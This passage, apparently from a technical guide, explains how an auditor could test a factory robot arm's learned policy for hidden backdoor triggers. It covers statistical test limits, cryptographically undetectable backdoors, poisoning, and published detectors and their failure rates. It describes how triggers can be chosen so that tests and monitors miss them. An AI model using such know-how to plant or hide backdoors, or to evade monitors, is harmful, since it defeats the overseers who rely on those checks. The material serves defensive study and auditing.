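| 100,000 | 50 days | 0.005% | 1 in 33,333 |

A test can trigger the sabotage without the auditor noticing. In 30,000 picks, a healthy arm would drop about 60 parts, give or take eight. The trigger would appear about three times, and nobody could detect three extra drops in that total. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. The auditor should therefore apply the rule of three only to events that a healthy arm never causes, such as throwing a part or reaching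 outside the work area, and should watch the video of every ordinary drop.

Some statisticians prefer to start from a prior, an assumption about the rate before any testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that when an event has never occurred, priors meant to assume nothing in particular can give conflicting results. After 1,000 clean picks, the 95% limit is 0.30% with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, but 0.19% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. They recommend using what is known about the event, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This difference matters less to the auditor than whether the test picks resemble the ones the arm will make later.

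### Limits known from safety-critical software

At 2,000 picks a day, a limit of one dangerous movement in 10,000 picks would allow one every five days. If the factory wanted no more than one in ten years, or 7.3 million picks, the auditor would need about 22 million clean picks, which would take the arm 30 years.

Engineers who write software for aircraft met this problem long ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software doesn't wear out. Any mistake in a program is there from the start, and the program seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive at random. They derive the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the complement of the formula above. For a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculate that one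 copy would have to run for more than a million years before its first expected failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years.

Fixing each mistake as it turns up doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the record of one program, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Similarly, if the supplier retrains the arm's policy after a failed test, the earlier clean picks are not direct evidence about the new policy.

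Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which considered more than testing. They found that testing, trends in past failures, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, could fall short of some real requirements by several orders of magnitude. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

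Simulation would allow many more test picks. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but they add that the doubt then moves to the simulator and the program that judges each result. A simulated conveyor may lack the one reflection or object that changes the policy's behavior. Littlewood and Strigini also explain that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available for the particular system, correcting readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit.

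### A trigger that the tests never include

All these calculations assume that conditions occur about as often in the tests as they will in use. The auditor has some reason to accept this if the bug is accidental, since nobody arranged for it to stay hidden, but a saboteur may have chosen the trigger because no test would include it.

Suppose the trigger is a blue mug beside the tray, and nobody takes a mug near the conveyor during the tests. Then *p* is zero, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals one however large *n* is. Like the first thousand picks, a million more under the same conditions would not include the trigger. The rule of three still gives a correct upper limit on how often the failure occurs under the test conditions, but that limit doesn't apply to a factory where people take mugs near the conveyor.

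Someone may also choose how often the trigger appears in use. If a saboteur can carry a mug past the conveyor, the trigger could be absent for a year and then appear in every pick for an afternoon, which no average rate from the tests would predict.

### What cryptography rules out

An auditor who can't find the trigger by testing might examine the policy itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models this examination can fail too. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

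An auditor receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is "undetectable" in the theorem's sense if no efficient procedure can tell which it is with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A computer with unlimited time might still succeed, so the theorem limits what an auditor can calculate in practice.

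Much depends on the auditor's access:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only: send inputs, see outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Full access to weights and training data | A network with one hidden layer, built on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |
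| Full access to weights and training data | A random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common simple type | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

The backdoor in the first row responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to conceal the signature check, so an auditor who reads the weights might notice it, but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

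The other two results are stronger because they hold even when the auditor can read everything. Both concern simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers, which still look random. For the result in the second row, an auditor would have to solve a problem about finding short distances in a many-dimensional grid of points to recognise the tampering. The same problem is the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the result in the third row, the auditor would have to find a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy quantities.

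### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that any robot on sale has one. Its strongest part, the result for readable weights, also doesn't cover the factory's kind of policy. A VLA model has many layers, and its developers train it by gradient descent, adjusting the weights step by step on recorded demonstrations. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the readable-weights result as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks trained this way.

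The result for queries is harder to dismiss because, although it concerns classifiers, nothing in the argument obviously prevents a similar backdoor in a program that outputs movements. However, the trigger would be a precise change to the input, which camera noise might disrupt. The backdoor can be made to tolerate some disturbance, but these papers do not show that it would work through a factory camera.

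The attacker in the theorem also controls training. Someone who only adds bad demonstrations to a dataset has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such tampering would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

An investigator has a better chance of finding a backdoor after it has acted than an auditor had beforehand. If the robot saved the exact picture it received, an engineer may be able to reproduce the wrong movement by feeding that picture to the policy again. In the random Fourier features construction, anyone who can compare a single triggered input with the original input can recover the key.

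*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues, who put a cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that an auditor who has the weights still can't activate the backdoor, which is different from being unable to detect it.

Kaneko's own result favours the defender when the attacker installs a backdoor only through labelled training examples. Every backdoor contains a rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. The training procedure must be able to learn that rule from the attacker's examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

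Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule, one easy and one hard. With 10,000 triggers in training, the models learned the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With only 100 triggers, neither did much better than guessing even on the easy rule. Because these were language models, it is unclear how many examples a robot policy would need.

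The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an acceptance auditor whose tests have all gone well has none. Kaneko says that reconstructing a known backdoor's rule is a separate problem from discovering that a backdoor exists. The result would be more useful to the engineers investigating the dropped parts, who have some failures to learn from. The result also covers only tampering through labels, but a supplier who trained the policy could have changed the weights directly.

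### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Their method builds on an older way of correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a dial that returns to zero after 999, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of questions. Someone who wants 700 + 500 can pick a random number, say 380, and ask for 700 + 380, which is 80 on the dial, and 500 − 380, which is 120, instead of asking directly. They then ask for 80 + 120 and get 200, the right answer. All three replies are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which questions the program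 gets wrong.

This works because addition lets a user split one question into random ones and combine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other regular functions, including small decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect model beyond what a user can check, such as its accuracy, and the user only needs to query it.

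Nobody has shown that grasping has such a structure. There is no known way to derive the right movement for a picture of a metal part from the right movements for a set of random pictures. The method might suit a simpler part of the robot, such as a small correction step that converts a position error into joint angles, but applying it to the whole policy remains a theoretical possibility.

A more familiar method is to run the model on many slightly altered copies of the same input and average the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this neutralises any trigger smaller than the alterations, but larger alterations make the model less accurate. The 2024 paper warns that an attacker can also corrupt the outputs for all the nearby inputs. In the factory, a blue mug would still be recognisable after a little noise was added to the camera image.

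### What each kind of check assumes

No single check makes up for an unknown trigger, so the auditor has to choose which assumptions are easiest to defend.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes | Failures that depend on light, background or layout | The trigger is among the things the auditor varies |
| Search over objects | A particular object that makes the arm fail | The object is on the list and works alone |
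| Search over poses and past actions | A trigger in the robot's own state | The triggering states are common enough to sample |
| Comparison with another policy | Inputs on which the two behave differently | The policies don't share the fault, and the trigger is among the inputs |
| Provenance | Undocumented data, edits or versions | The records are honest and complete |
| Operating limits | Nothing, but they exclude some triggers and reduce the harm | Something outside the policy enforces them |

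The search grows quickly when it covers combinations of objects. Testing 300 objects twice each takes 600 picks, but they form 44,850 pairs, and testing each pair twice would take about 45 days. Searching sequences of past actions takes even longer. If the arm has ten distinguishable movements, there are a million sequences of six, and trying each once would take 500 days. If the task doesn't need the policy's record of earlier actions, the auditor can avoid part of this search by having the controller erase that record before each pick. This would rule out a sequence spread over several picks, but not one within a single pick.

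A second policy helps because a computer can compare the two policies' outputs on many recorded pictures without moving the arm. If the factory kept one picture from each pick over eight months, it has about 480,000 pictures. By the rule of three, a condition that appears in none of them probably occurs in fewer than one pick in 160,000.

The independence of the two policies is harder to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, so two independent versions would fail together about once in two million inputs. The actual versions failed together far more often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that separately developed versions improve reliability somewhat,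 so the comparison is still worth making. Two robot policies might share a base model or a public collection of demonstrations, and a backdoor planted in the shared model or data could then appear in both policies. The factory should ask the second developer to use a different base model and demonstrations recorded in the factory.

A policy's provenance is the history of who supplied its data, which model the developer started from, and who changed the policy afterwards. An auditor can't get a failure rate from provenance, but can use it as evidence that the policy may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini, in their retrospective, treat evidence of good development practice the same way for programs.

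Kaneko's list of ways a trigger can enter a model includes the labels in the training data, specially prepared inputs, the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, a secret supplied while the model runs, and an outside service that the model consults. An auditor can ask about each of these. A hash can prove that the factory received the approved file, but it doesn't rule out any of them. The last is impossible if the arm has no connection to outside computers.

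In principle, a supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply them, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training. This approach also suits a customer who only rents computing power, whereas the factory is paying for the supplier's expertise. If the demonstrations were poisoned, the policy would still be poisoned even with a proof that the training was done correctly.

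A fence and a force limit reduce the harm the arm can do. Other operating limits make the factory more like the test, so clean picks in the test become better evidence about later ones. A hood over the conveyor with its own lamp keeps mugs, shadows and sunlight out of the camera's view. If the arm accepts only one stored instruction, a trigger that depends on other wording, as in *TrapVLA*, can't reach the policy.

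### An acceptance plan for the arm

The auditor and the factory first agree on what the policy has to achieve. A dropped part costs little, so the factory will accept a drop rate near the old rate of one in 500. A thrown part or a movement outside the work area is a dangerous event, and a single one during the tests means the policy is rejected.

The cheap checks come first, because any change to the policy means starting the physical tests again:

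| Step | Robot time | Result needed | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the limits: fence, force limit, hood, fixed lamp, one instruction, no outside connection | An hour or two to test them | Each limit works even when the policy commands otherwise | Less harm, and fewer conditions to test |
| 2. Check provenance | None | The supplier accounts for the data, base model, random numbers and later edits | Fewer unexplained opportunities to plant a fault |
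| 3. Compare the policy with an independent one on 480,000 saved pictures | None | An ordinary explanation for every large disagreement | No obvious difference under past conditions |
| 4. Try 300 likely objects, two picks each | 600 picks | No object that repeatedly causes failure | None of them is a reliable trigger on its own |
| 5. Start 1,000 picks from random poses | 1,000 picks | No pose that repeatedly causes failure | Triggering poses are probably fewer than 1 in 333 |
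| 6. Make 30,000 ordinary picks | 15 days | No dangerous event and at most 75 drops | Dangerous events in fewer than 1 in 10,000 picks under these conditions |

In step 3, the auditor might look at every picture for which the two policies place the hand more than 20 millimetres apart. If the policies differed that much on one picture in a thousand, the auditor would have 480 to examine. Many of the differences would be harmless, because there is often more than one good way to grip a part.

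The object search goes beyond the limits set in step 1, since a hood can be left open. The auditor places tools, gloves, mugs, labels and phones in view, in a different spot for each of the two picks. In Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' tests on two industrial arms, 36 of 40 triggered rollouts failed in the way the attacker chose. If a trigger on the list caused failure that often, it would go unnoticed in both picks only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A healthy arm would also drop one or two parts during the 600 picks, so the auditor does ten more picks with any object that was in view during a drop. A trigger would cause about nine failures in those ten picks, while a healthy arm would drop two or more parts in only about one in 5,000 such sets of ten. Changing the objects by hand, at three minutes each, takes about 15 hours.

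Step 5 is the weakest of the physical tests. If a backdoor responds to one starting pose in a thousand, testing 1,000 random poses would miss it 37% of the time. The same test would nearly always miss a backdoor that needed a much more exact pose.

In step 6, a policy that drops one part in 500 would average 60 drops and exceed the limit of 75 about 3% of the time. One that drops one part in 300 would average 100 drops and pass less than 1% of the time. Three of the 60 drops could still be triggered ones, so the auditor watches the video of each drop and notes what was in view. If the same object or movement keeps appearing, the auditor goes back to step 4 with that object or to step 5 with that movement.

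The physical tests take less than three weeks of robot time. If the policy passes, the auditor can certify that, in this cell and with these parts, dangerous events probably occur in fewer than one pick in 10,000, and that none of the 300 objects reliably makes the arm fail. The auditor can't certify that the policy has no backdoor. The results would still be consistent with one dangerous event every five days, so nobody should work inside the fence while the arm is running.

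The certificate should identify the policy file by its hash, and an independent party should keep a copy of the file. If the supplier later sends an update, its hash won't match the one on the certificate, and the factory must choose between keeping the old policy and paying for another three weeks of tests.

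## Detecting hidden triggers in a trained policy

A detector that runs alongside the policy may catch a backdoor that the auditor's tests missed, because it will be running when the trigger appears. But it has to detect that the trigger has appeared without a description of what to look for, and it can't stop the arm for every harmless change, such as a new lamp.

Defences differ mainly in what they inspect:

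| What the defence inspects | How it works | What the defender needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Finds and removes a suspicious part of the camera picture | Clean recordings of the task | Before the policy receives the picture |
| Internal activations | Compares the values inside the network with those from normal rollouts | Access to the network's internals and rollouts known to be free of triggers | During each decision, or a few decisions late |
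| Planned actions | Judges whether each step makes sense in its surroundings | A readable plan and a trusted judge | Before each step |
| The model itself | Retrains or edits the policy | Computing time, clean data and sometimes the trigger | Before the robot goes back to work |

### Cleaning the picture

Altering the whole camera image seems to do little to stop a backdoor. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compressed the images or added noise to them in simulations of two kinds of backdoor, and the robot still failed every rollout with the trigger. On the hardest set of tasks, the noise also cut one policy's success rate without the trigger from 94.0% to 85.0%.

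Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, who planted backdoors in two industrial arms, tried a more selective method. Their program uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the picture belong to the task. It then searches the rest of the scene for areas that receive a lot of the policy's attention, a measure of how much the network draws on each part of the picture, and alters those pixels before the policy receives them. They compared this with fine-tuning the backdoored policy on clean demonstrations. The task was colour sorting, with the trigger in view:

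| Defence | Rollouts in which the attack worked | Rollouts in which the robot completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (2%) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning (4%) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning (8%) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Online input cleaning | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The counts in the last row add up to six, although there were only five rollouts. The published table includes no explanation, but a rollout might count as both a successful attack and a completed task if the robot dropped a screw, picked it up again and sorted it correctly.

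The completed tasks are stronger evidence for input cleaning than the attack results are. If input cleaning were no better than fine-tuning, a split of five completed tasks to none would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and a split of one successful attack to four, or a more favourable one, about 10% of the time.

To measure how much the defence slowed the robot, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues counted the task cycles it completed in ten minutes. On a powerful desktop graphics card (an RTX 4090), the robot completed 31 cycles without the defence and 32 with it. On a smaller computer made for robots (a Jetson AGX Orin), it completed 32 without the defence and 29 with it. The defence can't have made the robot faster, so the one-cycle gain on the desktop card is presumably chance. The three-cycle loss on the Jetson may be chance too, but if it is real, a 9% slowdown would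 mean nearly 190 fewer picks a day at the factory.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the study preliminary. They acknowledge that the method assumes a visible trigger in the scene's background, and that triggers in language would need a different filter. They don't report how often the program altered pictures that contained no trigger.

### Retraining the policy

Fine-tuning probably failed because clean demonstrations don't contain the trigger. The policy already handles them well, so training on them may hardly change its response to the trigger.

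Fu and colleagues saw the same problem in many more rollouts when they fine-tuned a policy containing INFUSE, a backdoor meant to survive further training. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 488 of 500 simulated rollouts without the trigger and in none of 500 with it. An owner who tested it only without the trigger would have thought the fine-tuning had gone well.

More drastic repairs can damage the policy. Pruning removes units of the network that look suspicious, and in the one complete test the pruned policy failed all 500 ordinary rollouts. In the incomplete runs, ordinary success ranged from zero to 43%. Fu and colleagues also tried resetting the 20% of the network's modules that differed most from a clean base model. Against INFUSE, this raised success with the trigger present from zero to 77% on one set of tasks but only to 1% on another.

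*TMT*, published in October 2026, describes a more successful kind of retraining that requires knowing the trigger. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy produces the correct movement for a scene without the trigger, and a second copy learns to make that movement whether or not the trigger is present. In preliminary simulations with three backdoors, the success rate with the trigger rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while the rate without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The factory could use this method after an investigation had identified the trigger, but the acceptance auditor could not, because the training needs scenes that contain it.

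### Abnormal attention

A VLA model divides each camera picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It recalculates the tokens at each layer before it outputs a movement. A trigger may leave a trace in these internal values, called activations, even if the picture looks ordinary to a person.

In *When Attention Betrays* (February 2026), Li, Fu and colleagues found that attention in the early layers of the network looked much the same with and without a trigger, but in the later layers it shifted from the object of the task to the trigger. Their method, Bera, uses this shift to find suspicious tokens and remove them.

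Bera needs a sample of clean, successful rollouts to establish what tokens normally look like. For each new token *b*, it then calculates

*s* = (*b* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*b* − μ),

where μ is the average normal token and Σ is the normal scatter, as in Xue and colleagues' formula for residuals. Bera treats a token as suspect only if *s* is above a limit and the token is also in the group that receives the most attention in the later layers. It hides the corresponding patches, a second network fills them in from their surroundings, and the policy receives the repaired picture.

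Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two VLA models and four tasks, including grasping a can and shaking hands, with 30 trials in each condition. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered a tenth of the view. Bera reduced the attack's success rate in triggered trials from 90–97% to 3–13%. Task success without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one trial in 30, so any unnecessary repairs did little harm. Li and colleagues don't report how long it takes to fill in a picture.

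The robot sometimes failed its task even when the defence stopped the attack. With one of the models, it performed the correct action in 74% of triggered trials on average, and the attack still worked in about 8%. In the remaining trials, about one in six, the robot apparently failed in some other way. An operator could easily mistake these failures for ordinary malfunctions, so a planted fault can go unrecognised even when the defence succeeds.

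Li and colleagues also found that Bera worked less well when the trigger suited the scene. The checkerboard results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an ordinary object used as a trigger on a factory table.

### Uncertainty across the picture

Fu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Bera, built a monitor called TrustVLA that detects triggers from a different trace. It estimates from the network's activations how uncertain the network is about each patch of the picture. This uncertainty normally varies across the picture, but it became nearly uniform when a trigger was in view. When the monitor's score passes a limit set from clean rollouts, TrustVLA hides small areas of the picture until it finds one whose removal brings the score back to normal. It then fills in that area and passes the picture to the policy.

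In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts triggered by BadVLA and all 2,000 triggered by INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in the 2,000 clean rollouts for each backdoor. By the rule of three, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or three false alarms a day at the factory's pace.

The monitor needs enough clean examples to learn what is normal. In a separate test on saved activations, the false-alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean examples and 2.5% with forty. The monitor added little delay. On ordinary pictures, it took an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds per decision, compared with a little over 100 for the policy itself. In triggered rollouts, where it sometimes had to search for the trigger and fill it in, the average was 16 to 50 milliseconds.

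Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a real arm, with 30 rollouts in each condition. The trigger cut successes from 17 to 1 when the arm put toy strawberries in a bowl, and from 28 to 1 when it stacked blocks. TrustVLA raised them to 15 and 24. On the strawberry task, a clean policy succeeded in 26 rollouts, compared with 17 for the backdoored policy without the trigger, so this backdoor seems to have harmed ordinary performance as well. An auditor who could compare the two policies might have noticed a problem before the trigger appeared.

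### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

A monitor's limits depend on the tasks its designers used to set them. If the factory starts picking a new part, the activations will change for a harmless reason. *TMT* presents a detector meant to handle such changes. It learns from clean rollouts of the suspect policy itself, so the factory would need access to the activations but not a second policy or any knowledge of the trigger.

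Let *H*ₗ be the tokens at layer *l*. The change from that layer to the next, divided by its normal size σₗ, is

Δₗ = (*H*ₗ₊₁ − *H*ₗ) / σₗ.

A small network learns from clean rollouts to predict Δₗ, the change at layer l, from *H*ₗ. During use, the detector compares the predicted and actual changes at one chosen layer and averages the largest errors. A second check measures how unusual the policy's input tokens are, given the previous decision. Either check can raise an alarm.

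The experiments used LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long simulated tasks such as putting two groceries in a basket. The detectors learned from clean rollouts of three tasks and then had to find triggers in the other seven. The comparison included ten other detectors, among them TrustVLA:

| Backdoor | Triggered rollouts the TMT detector caught | Clean rollouts it flagged | Its average delay, in policy decisions | Triggered rollouts TrustVLA caught | Clean rollouts TrustVLA flagged |
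|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA (disrupts the task) | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA (pursues another goal) | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 18.00% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA (opens the gripper) | 73.60% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.40% | 0.40% |

The TMT detector caught the most triggered rollouts for GoBA and DropVLA and tied for the most for BadVLA. But a false-alarm rate of 8.57% would mean about 170 false alarms a day at the factory. For DropVLA, the alarm came nearly six decisions after the trigger. Each decision covers several movements, so the part could already be on the floor by then. The alarm would help an investigator but might not prevent the damage.

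The detector also needs an earlier incident to match the results in the table. It uses a suspicious rollout from a familiar task to choose the layer for its prediction check. The tests on unfamiliar tasks began after this step, so the detector had already used evidence of the backdoor. The check on incoming tokens doesn't need an incident, but by itself it caught only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks.

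On a real robot arm with two familiar and two unfamiliar tasks, the TMT detector caught every GoBA rollout and flagged no clean ones. RND, a general-purpose novelty detector that scored only the robot's own state, did equally well. These results are encouraging for detection in general, but they don't show that TMT, the more elaborate method, is better than RND.

### Checking each planned step

Some robots write out a plan before they move, and a plan is much easier to read than activations. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) use a trusted LLM to judge such plans. Several of them also worked on MuTRAP, in which a compromised planner made a robot cut at a toy hand. Popular Science reports that the team presented both studies at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

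PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from a description of the room and then gives the judge one step at a time, along with the earlier steps and the state of the remaining objects. If the judge accepts a step, another LLM call predicts how it will change the room. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* gives the example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box. This is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in the box a few steps earlier.

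To test the idea, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour to make malicious versions. When six LLMs judged whole plans at once, they caught between 51% and 96% of the malicious ones, and at least 90% of the plans they flagged were malicious. Checking each plan step by step helped the three LLMs that had missed the most. With this method, the other three raised more false alarms without catching noticeably more attacks. For Grok-3-mini, for example, the share of flagged plans that were malicious fell from 93% to 69%. In a home where malicious plans are rare, that share would be much lower. The six LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might judge better.

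PROTEA would probably not detect a merely clumsy action, because it checks steps such as "grab the glass", which don't include grip force or the moment when the fingers open. A robot could correctly plan to move a part to a tray and still drop it on the way. PROTEA might not register the drop afterwards either, because its record of the room is based on what each step should do. The record would still list the part as in the gripper. A camera could correct the record, but that would show the judge only that the part had fallen, not why.

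Some clumsiness appears in the plan itself, and PROTEA can wrongly classify it as malicious. The LLMs that raised more false alarms flagged a robot for needlessly switching on a light and for throwing away clean towels. Gadget reports that the team will next study robot controllers and perception, including how a legged robot might fall. That work is closer to the problem of the dropped parts.

The method also requires a readable plan, which the factory's policy doesn't produce because it turns pictures directly into movements. For household robots, the method makes two LLM calls for every accepted step. That may be acceptable between chores, but would be far too slow for a program that corrects a movement many times a second.

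### What an alarm proves

A good result against known triggers is weak evidence that a detector will catch unknown ones. TrustVLA sets its limits without any triggered examples, but Fu and colleagues decided what to measure after studying BadVLA and INFUSE, and it was nearly perfect against those two. In the *TMT* comparison, it flagged clean rollouts more often than ones triggered by GoBA. Unfamiliar tasks can't fully explain this, because even with clean rollouts from all the tasks, it caught only 18.6% of GoBA rollouts and 10.0% of DropVLA rollouts.

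Those figures come from the developers of a rival detector, who adapted TrustVLA themselves and describe the comparison as post hoc. An independent test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing. Fu and colleagues claim to detect only visual triggers, and DropVLA's trigger included a word.

Still, a detector can catch a backdoor without being trained on its trigger. RND was trained only on clean rollouts and caught every GoBA rollout on the real arm. But in simulation it caught only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks, so a high detection rate in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another. If a supplier advertises a 99% detection rate, the factory should ask which backdoors, tasks and robots the figure covers.

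An alarm is also weak evidence of intent, because detectors react to anything unusual. Deep SVDD, another general-purpose anomaly detector, flagged 3.6% of clean rollouts, which contain no trigger, in the BadVLA test when trained on every task. When trained on only three tasks, it flagged 43.7% of clean rollouts on the others. In the factory, the new lamp might also cause false alarms.

*TMT* calls an incident "confirmed" when it passes the detector's own statistical tests, even without outside evidence that someone planted a backdoor. An investigator who found that word in a log could easily mistake it for proof of sabotage.

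Even if the engineers prove that one object makes the arm drop parts, the cause may be an accident in the training data. Suppose a tired operator kept releasing parts too early during a few demonstrations, and a red rag lay on the table each time. A policy trained on those recordings could learn to open the gripper whenever a red rag is in view. It would behave just like a policy with a planted backdoor, although nobody meant any harm.

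A detector is more useful for showing the engineers where to look. They could hide one small area at a time in the saved pictures from 100 drops and see whether the policy's command returns to normal. If hiding the same object or reflection restores the normal command in most of them, the engineers can reproduce the failure and search the training data for its origin. This requires the original pictures, so a defence that cleans its input should save each picture before altering it, or the trigger will be missing from the evidence.

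## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

Suppose the factory's records show that an unrecognised computer connected to the robot's controller one night last week. In the same week, a calibration value in the controller's software changed, and no work order mentions the change. Both events would fit sabotage, but to judge how likely it is, the engineers also need to know how often sabotage happens compared with ordinary faults.

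### How often robots fail, and why

Some field data on ordinary failures comes from surgical robots. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The rate was about 550 reports per 100,000 procedures between 2004 and 2011. It reached about 1,000 in 2013, but the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices by then, and publicity about the robots' safety may also have prompted more reports. Many problems go unreported, so the true rates are probably higher.

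The attacks on the RAVEN II made its arms jump, but a surgical team that sees an instrument move by itself has good reason to suspect a broken part first. The FDA reports include 1,078 cases of "unintended operation", such as uncontrolled movements and instruments that switched themselves on or off. That is 10.1% of all reports, although the study's abstract gives 8.6%. In 400 of the 1,078 cases, something had broken, such as a cable or wire.

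These records can't show how often sabotage occurs. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed a sample of the injury and death reports and sorted the causes into the inherent risks of surgery, technical problems with the robot and mistakes by the surgical team. A malicious software change would probably have been counted as a technical problem. It would also be wrong to apply the rule of three to the 1,078 reports and conclude that fewer than one in 360 involved sabotage, because the rule works only if somebody would have recognised sabotage when it occurred.

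The known cases of industrial sabotage don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many others went unrecognised. The engineers therefore have to assume a starting probability and check how much their conclusion depends on it.

### From a starting probability to a conclusion

Bayes' rule combines a starting probability, called the prior, with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

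The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under sabotage than under an ordinary fault:

P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | ordinary fault).

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that one robot breakdown in 10,000 is sabotage, which makes the odds 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that an unknown computer connects to the controller in 50% of sabotage cases and in 1% of ordinary breakdowns. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds become 50 to 9,999, and the probability of sabotage is

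50 / (50 + 9,999) ≈ 0.5%.

The odds are still about 200 to 1 against sabotage, even though the evidence is 50 times more likely under sabotage than under an ordinary fault, because ordinary faults were so much more common to begin with. Someone could easily mistake the 50 for odds of 50 to 1 in favour of sabotage.

The second piece of evidence is the software change. If an unexplained change turns up in 40% of sabotage cases and 0.2% of ordinary breakdowns, the likelihood ratio is 200. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the engineers can multiply the odds again, this time by 200. The odds become 10,000 to 9,999, so the probability of sabotage is about 50%.

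### Counting one event twice

The connection and the software change may not be independent. Perhaps the supplier's technician sometimes logs in from home, adjusts the calibration and forgets to file a work order. A single innocent remote session would then explain both.

Suppose that in ordinary breakdowns, one unknown connection in ten is a visit of this kind. Once the engineers know about the connection, the chance of an innocent software change is 10% instead of 0.2%. If the chance under sabotage is still 40%, sabotage makes the change only four times as likely. The combined likelihood ratio is then 50 × 4 = 200 instead of 10,000, and the probability of sabotage is about 2%.

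| Prior | After the connection alone | After both, if independent | After both, if a technician's visit could explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 91% | 17% |
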